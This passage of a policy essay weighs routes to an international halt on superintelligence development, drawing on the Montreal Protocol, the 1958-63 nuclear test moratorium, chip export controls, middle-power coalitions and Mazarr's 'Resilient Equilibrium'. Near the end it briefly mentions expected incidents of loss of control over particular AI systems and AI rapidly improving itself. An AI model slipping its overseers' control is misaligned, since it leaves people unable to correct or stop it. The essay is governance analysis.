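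Nobody wanted CFCs for power over other countries, and giving them up didn't make a state vulnerable. American officials estimated in the late 1980s that the United States would gain more than a trillion dollars from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did, at a cost of around $21 billion. The United States was better off acting whatever others chose, so this was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Superintelligence has the same structure if, as Andrea Miotti believes, everybody loses a race to build it. But a government that expects to control what it builds sees no such gain from stopping alone.

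Compliance was also easy to check. Countries report their own production and trade, but CFCs leak into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Secret AI training leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

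A halt could copy two parts of the Montreal Protocol, the trade restrictions and the fund. They gave reluctant countries a reason to join that didn't depend on how worried they were about ozone.

### Nuclear tests: a moratorium that anyone could leave

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, while the United States and Britain were about to begin theirs, so it gave up very little by stopping. By November all three had stopped while they met in Geneva to negotiate a permanent ban.

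The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all wanted to keep improving their weapons during their nuclear testing moratorium, and they had no agreed inspections. They relied on seismographs and aircraft that collected radioactive particles, which could detect large explosions but might miss small ones underground. At the end of 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. France was not part of the moratorium and tested its first bomb in 1960.

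The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, about two days after announcing it, and set off more than 50 bombs in roughly two months, including the largest ever exploded. It must have prepared for these tests while the talks were still under way. The United States began small underground tests within two weeks but took until April 1962 to begin a large series in the atmosphere. That spring, John F. Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

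Immediate detection made no difference in this case. The side that had prepared to leave gained a head start because the other side was slow to respond. A halt on AI training could collapse in the same way if one country kept its chips, staff and training plans ready and the other did not.

Kennedy tried again in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. He announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and less than two months later the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections; Washington wanted seven a year and Moscow offered three.

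Kennedy's pledge is the best example of one state's restraint leading to a binding treaty between rivals. It was conditional, easy to check and immediately reversible. But it succeeded partly because both sides could keep developing weapons underground, which they did at a faster rate than before. France and China refused to sign the treaty, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A halt to superintelligence would have to stop states from developing the technology they want, which the 1963 treaty did not attempt.

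### If Washington and Beijing agree first

The test ban also shows that other countries may not follow the two leading powers. France and China defied a treaty backed by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union because they could build bombs at home and thought they needed them. An AI halt would have an advantage here, because a country outside the coalition would need chips that the coalition controlled.

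Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join such a coalition. They think that many would join after coming to understand the danger, and that the agreement's benefits and sanctions would persuade the rest. Those incentives could work even on governments that don't fear superintelligence.

The two powers must first accept enforceable limits themselves, which is the hard part. Scher and colleagues also warn that delay makes the technical side harder, because chips spread, the supply chain becomes less concentrated and AI speeds up AI research. An agreement that two governments could verify in 2027 may be much weaker if they sign it in 2032.

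### If the chip suppliers move first

Chip controls are attractive because they don't need the consent of the country they restrain. In a recent precedent, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands announced their own equipment controls in 2023 after American pressure. A leading power can therefore get key supplier countries to join, at some cost to their companies.

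Those controls still let American companies buy chips. Suppliers that wanted a global halt would have to stop selling training chips to American companies too, which are among their best customers. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, and the Netherlands and South Korea are American allies, so they are unlikely to defy Washington over an industry so important to it. Restricting chip sales can therefore restrain China without its consent, but a global halt by this route would need American agreement.

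Applying the same limits to both countries would also change how Beijing saw the policy. China might believe that the aim was to stop the race if American factories also had to switch to inference-only chips. If only China lost access to chips, it would have good reason to see the policy as an attempt to keep it behind, retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and build its own factories faster. Limiting only China needs less political will in Washington, but it makes a later agreement harder.

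Even the second version stops only future production, so both countries could go on training with any existing chips they refused to declare.

### If middle powers move first

Middle powers have pushed for international limits and bans before. In the 1980s Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland formed the Toronto Group to press for stronger limits on CFCs. The group became much more influential when the United States joined. Canada later led the campaign for the 1997 treaty against landmines. More than 160 countries have joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Smaller countries can write a treaty and give it moral weight, but states that value the banned weapon can ignore it.

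Some advocates want France, Britain and the European Union to form a coalition on AI that any country may join. Members would announce in advance what kind of AI development they would treat as a threat, partly to influence opinion in countries that resist. They could also pool their inspectors and refuse to buy AI from companies that broke the coalition's rules. Dutch and German companies make equipment that every advanced chip factory needs, which gives Europeans some power if their governments are willing to use it against an ally.

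So far they have shown little sign of that. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the European Union has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, and that Britain has put American investment ahead of the regulation it had promised. In early September 2026, according to Forkast, all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise governments not to create new regulators specifically for AI. Nearly every halt plan needs such a regulator. The 22 countries that called for human control of AI later that month did not commit to excluding American models or withholding equipment.

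A coalition like this could still draft common rules, train inspectors and test equipment in its members' own data centres, so that the United States and China would have something ready to join. This would cost members far less than a trade dispute with Washington.

### Mazarr's less demanding start

Governments that won't stop AI development might still agree not to fight over it. Mazarr proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to deterrence by sabotage. He thinks the threat of sabotage isn't believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without nuclear weapons. He also thinks the threat would be dangerous, because nobody knows which step in a rival's programme should trigger an attack, and each side would grow more suspicious as it watched the other.

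His strategy has four parts. The two governments explain their intentions, cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each gathers better intelligence about AI progress abroad to recognise threats and trace attacks. Each keeps investing in AI so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. Above all, each makes its society harder to hurt by protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity and preparing to keep operating during disruption.

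The first steps require little sacrifice and don't depend on which state moves first. The United States could announce its promise as a formal doctrine, and could strengthen its own defences whatever China did. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but he sees them as a base for later agreements.

Resilience would also make it less harmful to be cheated, so a state would need less confidence in its rival before it held back.

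But Mazarr isn't proposing a halt, and some of his measures would make one harder. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of AI systems to protect them from attack, while MIRI wants chips gathered at declared sites. A promise never to attack a rival's AI programme would also rule out the Protective Actions that MIRI's agreement relies on. If governments want to keep the option of a halt, they should strengthen hospitals, power grids and computer networks first, and leave their data centres where satellites can find them.

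The proposal also assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so neither side will suddenly gain complete dominance. Mazarr expects separate incidents, including attacks by criminals and loss of control over particular systems. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with this. If he is right about the pace, states will have time to adapt and less need for a halt. If AI starts improving itself very quickly, protected power grids may not help much, and continued investment by both sides will have made this happen sooner.

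### Where the routes depend on a change of mind

Each route combines steps that governments already know how to take with at least one that depends on somebody powerful wanting something new.

| Route | Steps with a known mechanism | Steps that need a change of mind or a warning event |
|---|---|---|
| National law first | Regulators can stop domestic training; export controls can reward countries that pass similar laws | The United States passes the law; China gives up a chance to overtake |
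| US–China deal first | The two powers can cut off outsiders' chips and offer them benefits | Both prefer a halt to winning at the same time, and accept inspections |
| Chip supply first | A few suppliers can stop making training chips | Washington accepts the limit for its own companies; owners or their governments give up existing chips |
| Middle powers first | Members can write common rules and train inspectors | Members risk American anger; the United States and China join |

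The chip route has the most mechanisms to support it, and the middle-power route has the fewest. All four routes need the American government to change its position at some point. China's agreement can come later if other countries control its chip supply, but it would be needed eventually, because China already owns many chips and is learning to make its own.

A warning event that both powers see might help more than separate attempts to persuade them. If persuasion gives each government an independent 30% chance of coming to prefer a halt, the chance that both do is 9%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance of a serious warning event, which would have a separate 60% chance of convincing each government. Each still has a 30% chance of changing its mind, but the chance that both do is now 18%, because both are responding to the same event.

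Wilkinson and colleagues hope that such crises will prompt international action. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. They cite Covid-19 as a warning that a crisis can also produce a disjointed response. They found that governments respond best when they already have institutions, experts and monitoring equipment, so they recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies.

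Their successful cases are limited as precedents for a halt because governments made a dangerous activity safer and let it continue. After Chernobyl most countries with nuclear reactors kept them, and after 2008 banks went on lending. The ozone hole did eventually lead to a ban on CFCs, but industry could develop substitutes. An AI crisis might likewise lead to better incident reports, compulsory tests and safer data centres without persuading anyone to give up the race to superintelligence. Governments would be more likely to choose a halt if a draft agreement, a count of the world's chips and a tested way to inspect them were ready before the crisis. Otherwise, even governments willing to sign would need a year or more to prepare.
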